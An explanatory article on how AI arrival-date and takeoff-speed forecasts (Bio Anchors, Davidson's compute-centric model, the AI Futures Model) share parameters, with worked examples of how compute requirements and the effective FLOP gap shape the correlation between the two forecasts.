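# Why forecasts of AI arrival dates and takeoff speed move together: the shared parameters

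## What do timeline and takeoff forecasts measure, and which models produce both?

An AI timeline forecast estimates an arrival date, the calendar date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do all of an AI company's coding. A takeoff forecast estimates the time between two such levels, for example from AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. A fast takeoff is one with a short duration. An influential 2020 model produced only dates. Newer models simulate computing power, research and automation year by year, and produce both a date and a duration in the same run. In these simulations, takeoff is usually faster when powerful AI arrives earlier.

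A timeline or takeoff forecast means little until the forecaster names its milestones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026) compare two medians from one survey of AI researchers, who gave 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human labour. Full automation requires employers to deploy the machines, which probably accounts for some of the 69-year gap. But even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

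Takeoff speed is measured between two milestones, and forecasters have chosen different ones. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, measured from human-level AI to superintelligence. Another option is the time economic growth takes to climb from 5% to 30% a year. This is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could hold GDP back while AI capabilities advance quickly. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (20%-AI) to AI that could readily automate all of them (100%-AI), with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably reorganise their work around the AI, within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires.

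Davidson concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. A 5% threshold might reflect a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The 20% mark corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year of extra world output if firms used AI wherever it was profitable. In a shorter post of January 2023, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that capabilities would go from 20%-AI to 100%-AI in about three years, while deployment, if the AI were safe to use, would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks. Both are takeoff durations, and a reader can't tell from the number alone whether it refers to capabilities or deployment.

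### Effective compute

Most of these models put capabilities on a scale of *effective compute*, which is the physical computing work spent on training an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Suppose a developer in 2020 has a budget that buys 10²⁴ FLOP. Some years later the developer spends four times as much on chips that deliver 2.5 times as many FLOP per dollar, getting 10²⁵ FLOP. If better algorithms have also made training ten times as efficient, the new run is equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. Effective compute has grown a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (OOMs), while physical compute has grown tenfold.

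Because the three factors (software, hardware and spending) multiply, their growth rates add. A forecaster can therefore estimate each rate separately and sum them to get the speed at which AI moves along the scale.

The scale assumes that every algorithmic improvement is equivalent to extra compute, so it leaves out any new method that achieves what no amount of 2020-style training could have. Davidson accepts this limit for his own model, in which AI reaches human level by scaling and refining current methods. He also does not treat data and training environments as separate inputs.

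### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used effective compute to estimate when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her report, known as Bio Anchors, has three main factors: the FLOP needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, the algorithmic progress that lowers this requirement every year, and the growth of training runs as chips get cheaper and budgets get larger. Transformative AI becomes possible in the year when the compute of the largest run reaches that year's requirement. Cotra announced the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she cautioned that the numbers were still in flux.

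The training requirement is much the hardest of the three to pin down. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation yields general intelligence, then asked how much computation "training" a brain had taken. There is no single answer, so she gave weights to several, which a 2022 explainer from the research institute Epoch AI sets out:

| Anchor | What it compares training with | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
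|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power; quick feedback in training | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
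| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the other two factors, she extended existing trends. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

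Together, these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year. PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The medium-horizon anchor is ten orders of magnitude higher, or about 33 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, reaching it would take about 26 years, until the late 2040s. This rough calculation ignores Cotra's caps and all the other anchors, but its result is close to her median of 2050.

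This method doesn't produce a takeoff forecast, because each scenario has only one threshold, which the trend lines cross once. A forecaster could add a lower threshold for weaker AI and measure the time between the two crossings, but crossing the lower one wouldn't change the trends. The model leaves out any revenue that AI below the original threshold earns and any help it gives with designing chips or writing better training software. If partly capable AI speeds up the development of its successors, the measured time would be too long.

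### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded, keeps the training requirement but makes two main changes to the rest. First, software and hardware improve at rates that depend on research spending, instead of at fixed rates. The equations come from growth economics, and in them progress depends on accumulated research effort and usually gets harder with time. Second, AI starts doing work before it reaches human level, both in the wider economy and in AI research.

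The *effective FLOP gap* links effective compute to work. It is the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. With his best-guess settings, AI can perform 20% of tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶.

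At each time step, the simulation multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run. That compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. AI then does that share of the work, including in hardware and software research. As a result, software and chips improve faster and GDP rises, which increases training budgets, so the next step starts with more effective compute.

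If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, so output at least doubles. AI may also do far more of its half than people did, which raises output further, but the human half remains a bottleneck. Under Davidson's guess at the strength of that bottleneck, the total gain is at most about eightfold.

The model's inputs include the training requirement, the size of the gap, the growth of human investment, the returns to hardware and software research, and the severity of bottlenecks. Its outputs are yearly paths for software, hardware, training budgets, effective compute and GDP. The arrival date is the year in which the simulated world reaches 100%-AI, and takeoff duration is the time it takes to get there from 20%-AI.

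In Davidson's simplest calculation, crossing a gap of four OOMs at half an OOM a year gives a takeoff of eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully in the full simulation lengthens this to about twelve years, and letting AI do part of the work cuts it to about five. The forecast date also moves earlier. With the same distribution of training requirements as Bio Anchors, Davidson's median year for full automation is 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors. Faster growth in training budgets contributed to that shift, but Davidson attributes more of it to the work of AI that falls short of human level.

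Epoch AI later built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) around a similar loop in which investment buys compute and compute drives automation.

### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could base their estimates on measurements of AI systems as well as brains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had been estimating their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends the trend in time horizons to set the compute requirement for its first milestone, AI that could replace a company's programmers. The forecaster chooses the time horizon AI would need for this, and the trend gives the effective compute at which AI would reach it. The model then simulates when developers reach that level,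 given projected growth in compute and staff and the help AI itself gives to research.

The project, which also published the *AI 2027* scenario, divides its forecast into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of an AI company. Formally, a system qualifies if a present-day company could replace all its human coders with it, use no more than 5% of its compute to run it, and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

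In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Faster coding lets a company build experiments sooner, but the company soon runs short of compute to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and can fully automate AI research. The third stage follows AI as it improves itself, up to artificial superintelligence (ASI) and beyond. ASI here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. The speed of this stage depends heavily on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

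The model takes in forecasts of compute and staffing, the time-horizon trend and the horizon required for an AC, estimates of how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research, and several assumptions about taste. It outputs AI's contribution to software research over time and the dates of the milestones along the way. The project usually measures takeoff from AC to ASI, but when comparing its results with those of *AI 2027* it starts from the superhuman coder (SC), a more demanding milestone. An SC is an AI as productive as a company whose coders all matched its best one, each working 30 times as fast and with 30 copies. Takeoff measured from SC excludes any time the same simulation spends between AC and SC.

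These durations and Davidson's measure different things. His takeoff ends when AI could do all human cognitive work, while the AI Futures Model continues to systems far beyond that. Davidson also simulates the automation of chip design and of the whole economy, whereas the AI Futures Project models only software research and uses judgement to adjust its final forecasts for what it omits. The project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that its conversion from research skill to general ability is very rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, trusts the model less on takeoff than on dates.

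In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cuts the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. He keeps the feedback from automation to research, but treats coding and research taste as one skill and lets automation approach 100% without reaching it. He presents the result as a forecast of dates only, since it has no second phase in which superhuman taste speeds research further. But it does include a takeoff under a definition like Davidson's, because it tracks the automated share of AI research continuously. Kwa estimates that this share was 25% to 50% in January 2026, already past the 20% mark, but the model still gives the number of years between 50% and 99%.

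### Reading the results

Nobody knows the right value for any of these inputs, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, draw one value for each, run the model, and repeat. Davidson did this 10,000 times. Half of the draws for a typical input fell between his conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, he kept its training requirement and drew the other inputs again. He also correlated some of the inputs, so that a run with a high training requirement was more likely to have a wide gap. Kwa, by contrast, drew his underlying assumptions independently. The spread of results reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs, and some of the correlation between arrival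 date and takeoff duration may come from correlations the forecaster built into the inputs.

The medians from 2020 and 2023 are now out of date. According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and the Full Takeoff Model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The project's own forecasts also change quickly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the AC moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, and its next update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

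Each run of these models produces both a date and a takeoff duration, and quoting the two medians separately hides which dates go with which durations. In an invented example, five equally likely runs reach full automation in 2028, 2030, 2034, 2042 and 2050, after takeoffs of 1, 8, 10, 2 and 3 years respectively. The median date is 2034 and the median takeoff is three years, but takeoff lasts ten years in the 2034 run and eight years in the run with the next closest date. This pattern can arise when an input shortens takeoff but delays arrival, as a narrow gap between 20%-AI and 100%-AI does in Davidson's model. If every input pushed both forecasts in the same direction, the two medians would tend to come from similar runs and the pair would be a fair summary. Davidson's published medians also cover different sets of runs, since the date median includes all runs and the takeoff median includes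 only those that reach full automation by 2100.

Median forecasts for arrival and takeoff, even when fairly paired, mislead anyone who plans for an early arrival. In 17% of all runs of the December 2025 AI Futures Model, AI improved itself at least as aggressively as the group had assumed in *AI 2027*. That share rose to 35% among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Someone who expects a superhuman coder that early but uses the median takeoff from all runs is therefore counting on a slower takeoff than the model tends to produce after such an early arrival.

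## When does one parameter move both forecasts in the same direction?

A parameter moves both forecasts in the same direction when it changes how fast effective compute grows both before and during takeoff. Other parameters change only one forecast, or shorten one and lengthen the other. Two formulas are enough to sort the parameters into these groups. The formulas form an illustrative model, not a published forecast, with starting values from Davidson's 2023 report.

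Let the *distance* be the number of OOMs between today's largest training run and the training requirement. Let the *speed* be the number of OOMs that effective compute gains each year. The *gap* is the effective FLOP gap, also in OOMs. Then:

- years until 100%-AI = distance ÷ speed
- takeoff duration in years = gap ÷ speed

Davidson used a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a largest existing run of 3 × 10²⁴, a distance of about 11.5 OOMs. His simplest calculation uses a gap of 4 OOMs between 20%-AI and 100%-AI and a speed of 0.5 OOMs a year. At that speed, 100%-AI is 23 years away, in 2046 counting from 2023. AI takes 15 years to reach the 20% mark and another eight to cross the gap. The table changes one input at a time.

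| Change | Distance (OOMs) | Gap (OOMs) | Speed (OOMs a year) | Years until 100%-AI | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 11.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 23 | 8 |
| Speed doubles | 11.5 | 4 | 1 | 11.5 | 4 |
| Requirement falls to 10³³ FLOP | 8.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 17 | 8 |
| Gap widens to 6 OOMs | 11.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 23 | 12 |

Doubling the speed halves both the time until AI arrives and the length of takeoff. Cutting the requirement a thousandfold brings both 20%-AI and 100%-AI forward by six years, so takeoff still lasts eight years. Widening the gap lengthens takeoff by four years, because AI reaches the 20% mark after 11 years instead of 15 while the date of 100%-AI stays the same.

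Speed is therefore a *same-direction parameter*. Raising it makes the arrival date earlier and takeoff shorter, and lowering it does the opposite. These formulas contain no *opposite-direction parameter*, which would shorten either the time to arrival or takeoff while lengthening the other. A forecaster who treats the three inputs as independent will get a positive correlation between time to arrival and takeoff length if they are unsure about speed, and no correlation if they are certain of it.

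According to *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation of the same framework, effective compute in the largest runs had grown by about 1 OOM a year over the previous decade. Higher spending accounted for about 0.5, cheaper compute for 0.1 and better algorithms for 0.4. Faster growth in any of these makes effective compute grow faster, which shortens both the predicted time until AI arrives and the predicted takeoff.

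For the takeoff period, the slides use speeds from 0.5 to 2 OOMs a year and gaps from 1 to 8 OOMs. The fastest takeoff crosses 1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year and takes half a year. The slowest crosses 8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year and takes 16 years, which is 32 times as long. Speed accounts for only a factor of four in that difference. The remaining factor of eight comes from the gap, which has no effect on the arrival date in the two formulas.

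It also matters when the speed changes. If effective compute grows twice as fast only until AI reaches the 20% mark, 100%-AI arrives after 15.5 years instead of 23, but takeoff still lasts eight years. A surge in spending that ended before takeoff would have this effect. If compute grows twice as fast only during takeoff, takeoff shortens to four years, so 100%-AI arrives four years sooner, after 19 years.

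### Correlation without a change in speed

Date and duration can move together even at a fixed speed if the inputs move together. A low requirement leaves room for only a small gap, so a forecaster who lowers one will often lower the other. Davidson compares three scenarios, pairing a requirement of 10³³ FLOP with a gap of 3 OOMs, 10³⁶ with 4 and 10³⁹ with 6. At 0.5 OOMs a year, the two formulas give waits of 17, 23 and 29 years and takeoffs of 6, 8 and 12 years. The earliest arrival comes with the shortest takeoff even though the requirement appears only in the date formula and the gap only in the duration formula.

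Davidson built other correlations into his Monte Carlo simulation. He assumed a strong correlation between the growth of investment in different areas of AI, so a run with rapidly growing spending on software research tends to have rapidly growing spending on hardware research. He also assumed a medium correlation between low training requirements and fast-growing investment, because spending that starts from a lower base has more room to grow. Runs that combine the two reach AI sooner for both reasons, and their takeoff is shorter too.

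The AI Futures Project gives two reasons why early arrival and fast takeoff are linked in its model. Some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, so they act much as speed does in the two formulas. The project also assumed a correlation between how quickly AI's coding improves and how quickly its research taste improves. Without that assumption the link would probably be weaker, but the shared parameters would still produce some of it.

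Feedback from automation can make the gap move the two forecasts in opposite directions. The two formulas leave out any research that AI does before takeoff ends. If AI starts to help at the 20% mark, a wider gap brings that help sooner, and 100%-AI arrives earlier even though takeoff lasts longer. *Takeoff speeds report*, the full text behind Davidson's summary, likewise states that with the training requirement fixed, a faster takeoff means a longer wait, because earlier systems do less to speed up development.

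The illustration shows the same effect with one small change, if the speed doubles from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year once AI passes the 20% mark. With a gap of 4 OOMs, AI reaches the mark after 15 years and 100%-AI arrives four years later, after 19. With a gap of 6 OOMs, AI reaches the mark after 11 years and 100%-AI arrives six years later, after 17. The wider gap makes 100%-AI arrive two years earlier and takeoff last two years longer.

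Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, has another reason to doubt that early arrival goes with fast takeoff, even though his own model has that pattern. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute will have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach the relevant thresholds will use it inefficiently.

### Adding up the effects

A model with many uncertain inputs can contain some parameters that move both forecasts in the same direction and others that move them in opposite directions, so a forecaster needs a way to add up their effects. People who calibrate instruments have a rule for this. If someone measures both coordinates of a point with the same instrument, any error in the instrument affects both readings, so the two errors are related. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2011), a guide from the International Organization of Legal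 Metrology (OIML), covers calculations with several outputs, which generally correlate because they depend on the same inputs, even when those inputs are independent of each other.

The rule calculates a *covariance*, which is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. Covariance is positive when the two tend to be high or low together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both standard deviations (roughly, each quantity's typical distance from its mean) gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

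The guide states the rule in matrix form. OpenBfS's *Extension to several output quantities*, part of the documentation for some measurement software, has it as a sum over pairs of inputs. Applied to the two forecasts, with x₁, x₂ and so on standing for the inputs, the sum is:

Cov(date, duration) ≈ Σᵢ (∂date/∂xᵢ) × (∂duration/∂xᵢ) × Var(xᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (∂date/∂xᵢ) × (∂duration/∂xⱼ) × Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here ∂date/∂xᵢ is how far the date moves when input xᵢ rises by one unit and the other inputs stay the same, and Var(xᵢ) is the input's variance, the square of its standard deviation. The first sum multiplies each input's effect on the date by its effect on the duration and by its variance. The second sum covers inputs that vary together, and multiplies one input's effect on the date by another's effect on the duration and by the covariance of the two inputs.

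A parameter adds a positive term to the first sum if it moves both forecasts in the same direction, and a negative term if it moves them in opposite directions. An input that moves only one forecast adds nothing to that sum, but it weakens the correlation by increasing that forecast's variance. An input that the forecaster holds fixed also adds nothing, however strongly it affects both forecasts, because each term is multiplied by the input's variance, which is zero here.

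The rule is an approximation that treats every effect as linear, but dividing by speed is nonlinear. For a distance of 11.5 OOMs, going from 0.5 to 1 OOM a year saves 11.5 years, while going from 1 to 1.5 saves fewer than four. The OIML guide recommends Monte Carlo simulation when a linear approximation is poor. The rule still works for small uncertainties, and it shows where the sign of a correlation comes from.

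In the version of the illustration with feedback, the gap is 4 OOMs and the speed starts at 0.5 OOMs a year, then doubles at the 20% mark. Its forecasts are 19 years to 100%-AI and a four-year takeoff. Suppose the forecaster is unsure about the initial speed and the gap, treats them as unrelated, and gives them standard deviations of 0.05 OOMs a year and 0.5 OOMs, respectively.

Raising the speed by one standard deviation brings the date forward by about 1.9 years and shortens takeoff by about 0.4 years. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive (+0.76). Widening the gap by one standard deviation brings the date forward by half a year and lengthens takeoff by half a year, for a product of −0.25. The covariance is the sum of the two products, +0.51, and the correlation is about +0.4, so early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff.

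Now suppose the forecaster triples the gap's standard deviation to 1.5 OOMs. The gap's term grows ninefold, to −2.25, the covariance falls to −1.49, and the correlation is about −0.4, so early arrival now tends to go with slow takeoff. The equations and the central forecasts of 19 years and four years stay the same. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the speed also triples, the rule gives a correlation of +0.4 again, because the sign depends on how uncertain the two inputs are relative to each other.

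Adding the training requirement brings in the second sum. In this illustration, each extra OOM of requirement delays 100%-AI by two years and leaves takeoff unchanged. The uncertainty about the gap stays wide, and the requirement has a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. If the requirement is unrelated to the gap, the covariance stays at −1.49, but the dates are more spread out, so the correlation between date and duration weakens to about −0.2. If the forecaster instead assumes that high requirements tend to come with wide gaps, with a correlation of 0.5, the second sum adds 3.0 to the covariance and the correlation between date and duration becomes about +0.2.

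| Standard deviation of speed | Standard deviation of gap | Requirement | Covariance | Correlation of date and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Certain | +0.51 | +0.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | Certain | −1.49 | −0.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | Uncertain, unrelated to the gap | −1.49 | −0.2 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | Uncertain, correlated with the gap | +1.51 | +0.2 |

In the last two rows, the sign depends entirely on whether the forecaster links the requirement to the gap. Davidson gave this link medium strength in his simulation because he thinks that if full automation needs some very expensive form of training, AI is more likely to manage 20% of tasks with far cheaper training. He set the strength by judgement and thinks he has overestimated the correlations between his inputs, which would make his most extreme outcomes too extreme.

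## How does the compute needed for full automation affect both forecasts?

Davidson's median training requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, which assumes that experts in 2020 had two to five years to experiment with that much compute and design the run. In the previous section's two formulas, a lower requirement makes the date earlier and leaves takeoff unchanged, but in the full simulation it also shortens takeoff. When Davidson varied each input between its conservative and aggressive values and held the others fixed, the requirement affected takeoff more than any other input, including the gap.

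If full automation requires less compute, it arrives sooner because effective compute has less far to grow. Takeoff is also shorter, because a low requirement leaves no room for a wide gap between the compute needed for 20%-AI and for full automation, and because developers who reach 20%-AI early can still quickly raise spending on the largest training run.

### A low requirement rules out a wide gap

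The largest training run when Davidson wrote, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, clearly hadn't produced 20%-AI, so the gap has to fit between that run and the requirement. If the requirement is 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can be at most 11.5 OOMs. (Davidson's summary gives 7.5, which doesn't match his own figures.) He also doubts that a run 300 times larger, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, would have produced 20%-AI in 2023, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs.

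The table applies the same reasoning to other requirements. Its last column shows how much compute 20%-AI would need if the gap were always four OOMs, Davidson's best guess.

| Training requirement (FLOP) | Distance from the largest run (OOMs) | Widest gap if 20%-AI needs over 10²⁷ FLOP (OOMs) | Compute for 20%-AI with a four-OOM gap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁹ | 14.5 | 12 | 10³⁵ |
| 10³⁶ | 11.5 | 9 | 10³² |
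| 10³³ | 8.5 | 6 | 10²⁹ |
| 10³¹ | 6.5 | 4 | 10²⁷ |
| 3 × 10²⁹ | 5 | 2.5 | 3 × 10²⁵ |

A four-OOM gap is easily plausible if full automation requires 10³³ FLOP or more, and only just plausible if it requires 10³¹. At 3 × 10²⁹, the gap would mean that a run ten times the size of the largest one in 2023 could automate a fifth of cognitive work. Anyone who finds that implausible but thinks the requirement is that low has to conclude that the gap is narrower.

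Random draws often break this limit. If a simulation draws a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of six OOMs, 20%-AI needs only 10²³ FLOP, which developers had already passed. Davidson's rule of redrawing the other inputs in such cases lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to about 3.3, and this takes the typical takeoff from about five years to about four. (His final median of three years also allows for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy.)

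A low compute requirement for full automation limits the gap between that requirement and the compute needed to automate a fifth of tasks, but a high requirement doesn't guarantee a wide gap. AI that needs 10³⁹ FLOP to do all tasks might need nearly as much to do a fifth of them. The simulation can therefore produce late arrivals with short takeoffs, but very few early arrivals with long ones.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that he found it hard to make the model produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless the requirement was at least 10³⁸ FLOP. The requirement has to be this high because investment and AI's own contribution to research speed up progress across the gap. At a steady half OOM a year, any gap wider than five OOMs would take over ten years to cross, and the table's reasoning allows such a gap for any requirement above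 10³² FLOP. With the speedup, a ten-year takeoff needs a much wider gap, and so a much higher requirement.

The same limit also lets a forecaster reason from the gap to the requirement, as Davidson does in his best case for a slow takeoff. Suppose AI can do trillions of dollars' worth of work after training on short tasks, which takes little compute, but full automation needs training on tasks that take months. The gap would then be more than five OOMs, and the forecaster should raise the requirement to make room for it. Both lines of reasoning link a high requirement to a wide gap, but they lead to very different forecasts. Someone confident of a low requirement expects AI soon and a fast takeoff, while someone confident of a wide gap expects AI later and a slower takeoff.

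### Room to raise spending during takeoff

Developers can enlarge a training run quickly by giving it a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run's share could still grow by three to four orders of magnitude (OOMs), but that by 2030 it could grow by only one to two more. While the share is growing, he expects human investment alone to add about 0.7 OOMs of effective compute a year to the largest run. Once the share stops growing, he expects better software, better chips and a larger total supply of chips to add only about 0.4 OOMs a year.

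Extra room to raise the share matters most when the gap is narrow. Suppose raising the share can cover one OOM. If the gap is four OOMs, slower sources have to cover the other three, which takes about eight years. If the gap is two OOMs, they have to cover only one, which takes two to three years, so halving the gap cuts takeoff by about two thirds. A low requirement tends to produce both a narrow gap and plenty of room to raise the share, and Davidson finds that this combination accounts for most of the takeoffs shorter than a year in his simulation.

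If the requirement is high, developers use up this room on the way to 20%-AI, then cross the gap at the slower rate. Hardware progress may also slow, because a long wait brings chips closer to the limits of current technology. Davidson thinks both slowdowns are more likely when 20%-AI is hard to develop. Even so, his best guess is that AI will progress faster after 20%-AI than it did in 2023, because total investment will be larger and AI will be doing some of the research.

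### What the simulations give

Davidson ran the Monte Carlo simulation twice, once with his usual distribution of training requirements (median about 10³⁶ FLOP) and once with a distribution whose median is about 10³¹ FLOP.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of full automation** | | |
| 10th percentile | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| Median | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
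| 80th percentile | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| **Takeoff in the whole economy (years)** | | |
| 10th percentile | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 90th percentile | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| **Takeoff in AI research and development (years)** | | |
| 10th percentile | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Median | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 90th percentile | 14.6 | 9.1 |

Lowering the median compute requirement by five orders of magnitude moves the median arrival date almost ten years earlier and shortens the median takeoff in the whole economy by about 40%. The longest takeoffs shrink most, which is what we would expect if the main effect is to rule out wide gaps.

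Takeoff within AI research, measured from 20% to 100% automation of research tasks, changes much less. Its median falls by about 14%, and its 10th percentile rises slightly. So the compute requirement's effect on takeoff depends on which tasks the forecaster counts, and it almost disappears for the fastest takeoffs in AI research.

Runs that don't reach full automation by 2100 have no takeoff figure. They make up more than a tenth of runs with the higher requirements and far fewer with the lower ones. Davidson thinks full automation probably arrives very late only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow. Some of these runs may therefore have had short takeoffs, so the table may overstate how much a lower requirement shortens takeoff.

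Davidson's personal forecasts, which adjust the simulation for things it leaves out, show the same pattern. Each gives the probability that takeoff in the whole economy takes less than a stated time, assuming full automation is possible by 2100.

| Takeoff shorter than | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

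He called his probabilities "very much in flux", and his lower figure for the requirement was an illustration of what others believed.

In 2023 Kokotajlo suggested running Davidson's model with a much lower requirement, 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a gap of two OOMs (a factor of 100 instead of 10,000). He changed both because he thought a smaller requirement probably meant a smaller gap. The table of limits supports this, since it allows a gap of at most 2.5 OOMs at that requirement. He also doubled the returns to software research, to a value he considered closer to the evidence.

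With these settings, AI automates 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress becomes explosive in mid-2028. The 2026 figure is within the 25% to 50% range that Thomas Kwa of METR estimated for January 2026, though both estimates depend heavily on judgement. Because Kokotajlo changed three inputs together, the early date and short takeoff can't be due entirely to the compute requirement.

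### Why a higher requirement costs less time than it seems

Raising the compute requirement delays the date less in the Full Takeoff Model than in Bio Anchors, where each extra OOM just adds the time needed to reach it. With a requirement of 10³³ FLOP, Davidson's model reaches full automation in 2038 and Bio Anchors reaches its milestone in 2043. With 10³⁹ FLOP the dates are 2050 and 2062, so the six extra OOMs add 12 years in Davidson's model and 19 in Bio Anchors. Davidson also widens the gap from three OOMs in the first scenario to six in the second, which gives AI longer to help with its own development before it can do everything.

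Long waits also leave developers with far more compute for running AI than they need. Davidson calculates that by the time a developer can afford a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP, there would be enough compute to run about ten trillion copies of the resulting AI. Before then, developers could use spare compute to get more from a weaker system, by giving it much more time to think or having it generate many answers and pick the best. Davidson thinks this could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Including this effect moves his best-guess date about five years earlier, and he expects the shift to be larger for higher training requirements.

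A low compute requirement can also slow progress after full automation, because the developer can run fewer copies of the AI. Scott Alexander reproduces a calculation of this effect on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A training run of 10³² FLOP that lasts four months uses about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. If the developer then spends a tenth of that on AI researchers that each need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it can run 100 million of them. The same arithmetic for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP gives only 10,000 copies, half the assumed number of skilled human researchers already working on AI software.

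Davidson therefore warns that if full automation requires less than about 10²⁸ FLOP, there may not be enough copies of the AI to speed up research much. Early arrival would then go with a slower transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, rather than the usual faster one, though he still expects the transition to take less than a year. The arithmetic also assumes that each copy needs the same compute to run, however much was used in training, but an AI that needed less compute to train would probably need less to run too.

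### Estimating the requirement from brains

According to the AI Futures Project, forecasters were comparing computers with brains long before Bio Anchors. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, based their forecasts on how many operations a brain performs per second. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Cotra's Bio Anchors instead estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a brain, which is a much larger number.

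Davidson adopted Cotra's distribution with two changes. He raised the requirement by one order of magnitude, because automating every cognitive task is harder than having the impact of the Industrial Revolution, and he cut the probability that training would need more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. The rest of his model doesn't depend on brains and takes the requirement as a single number, so a forecaster who rejects the brain comparisons can substitute another estimate. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress, as Bio Anchors does, but its requirement doesn't come from biology.

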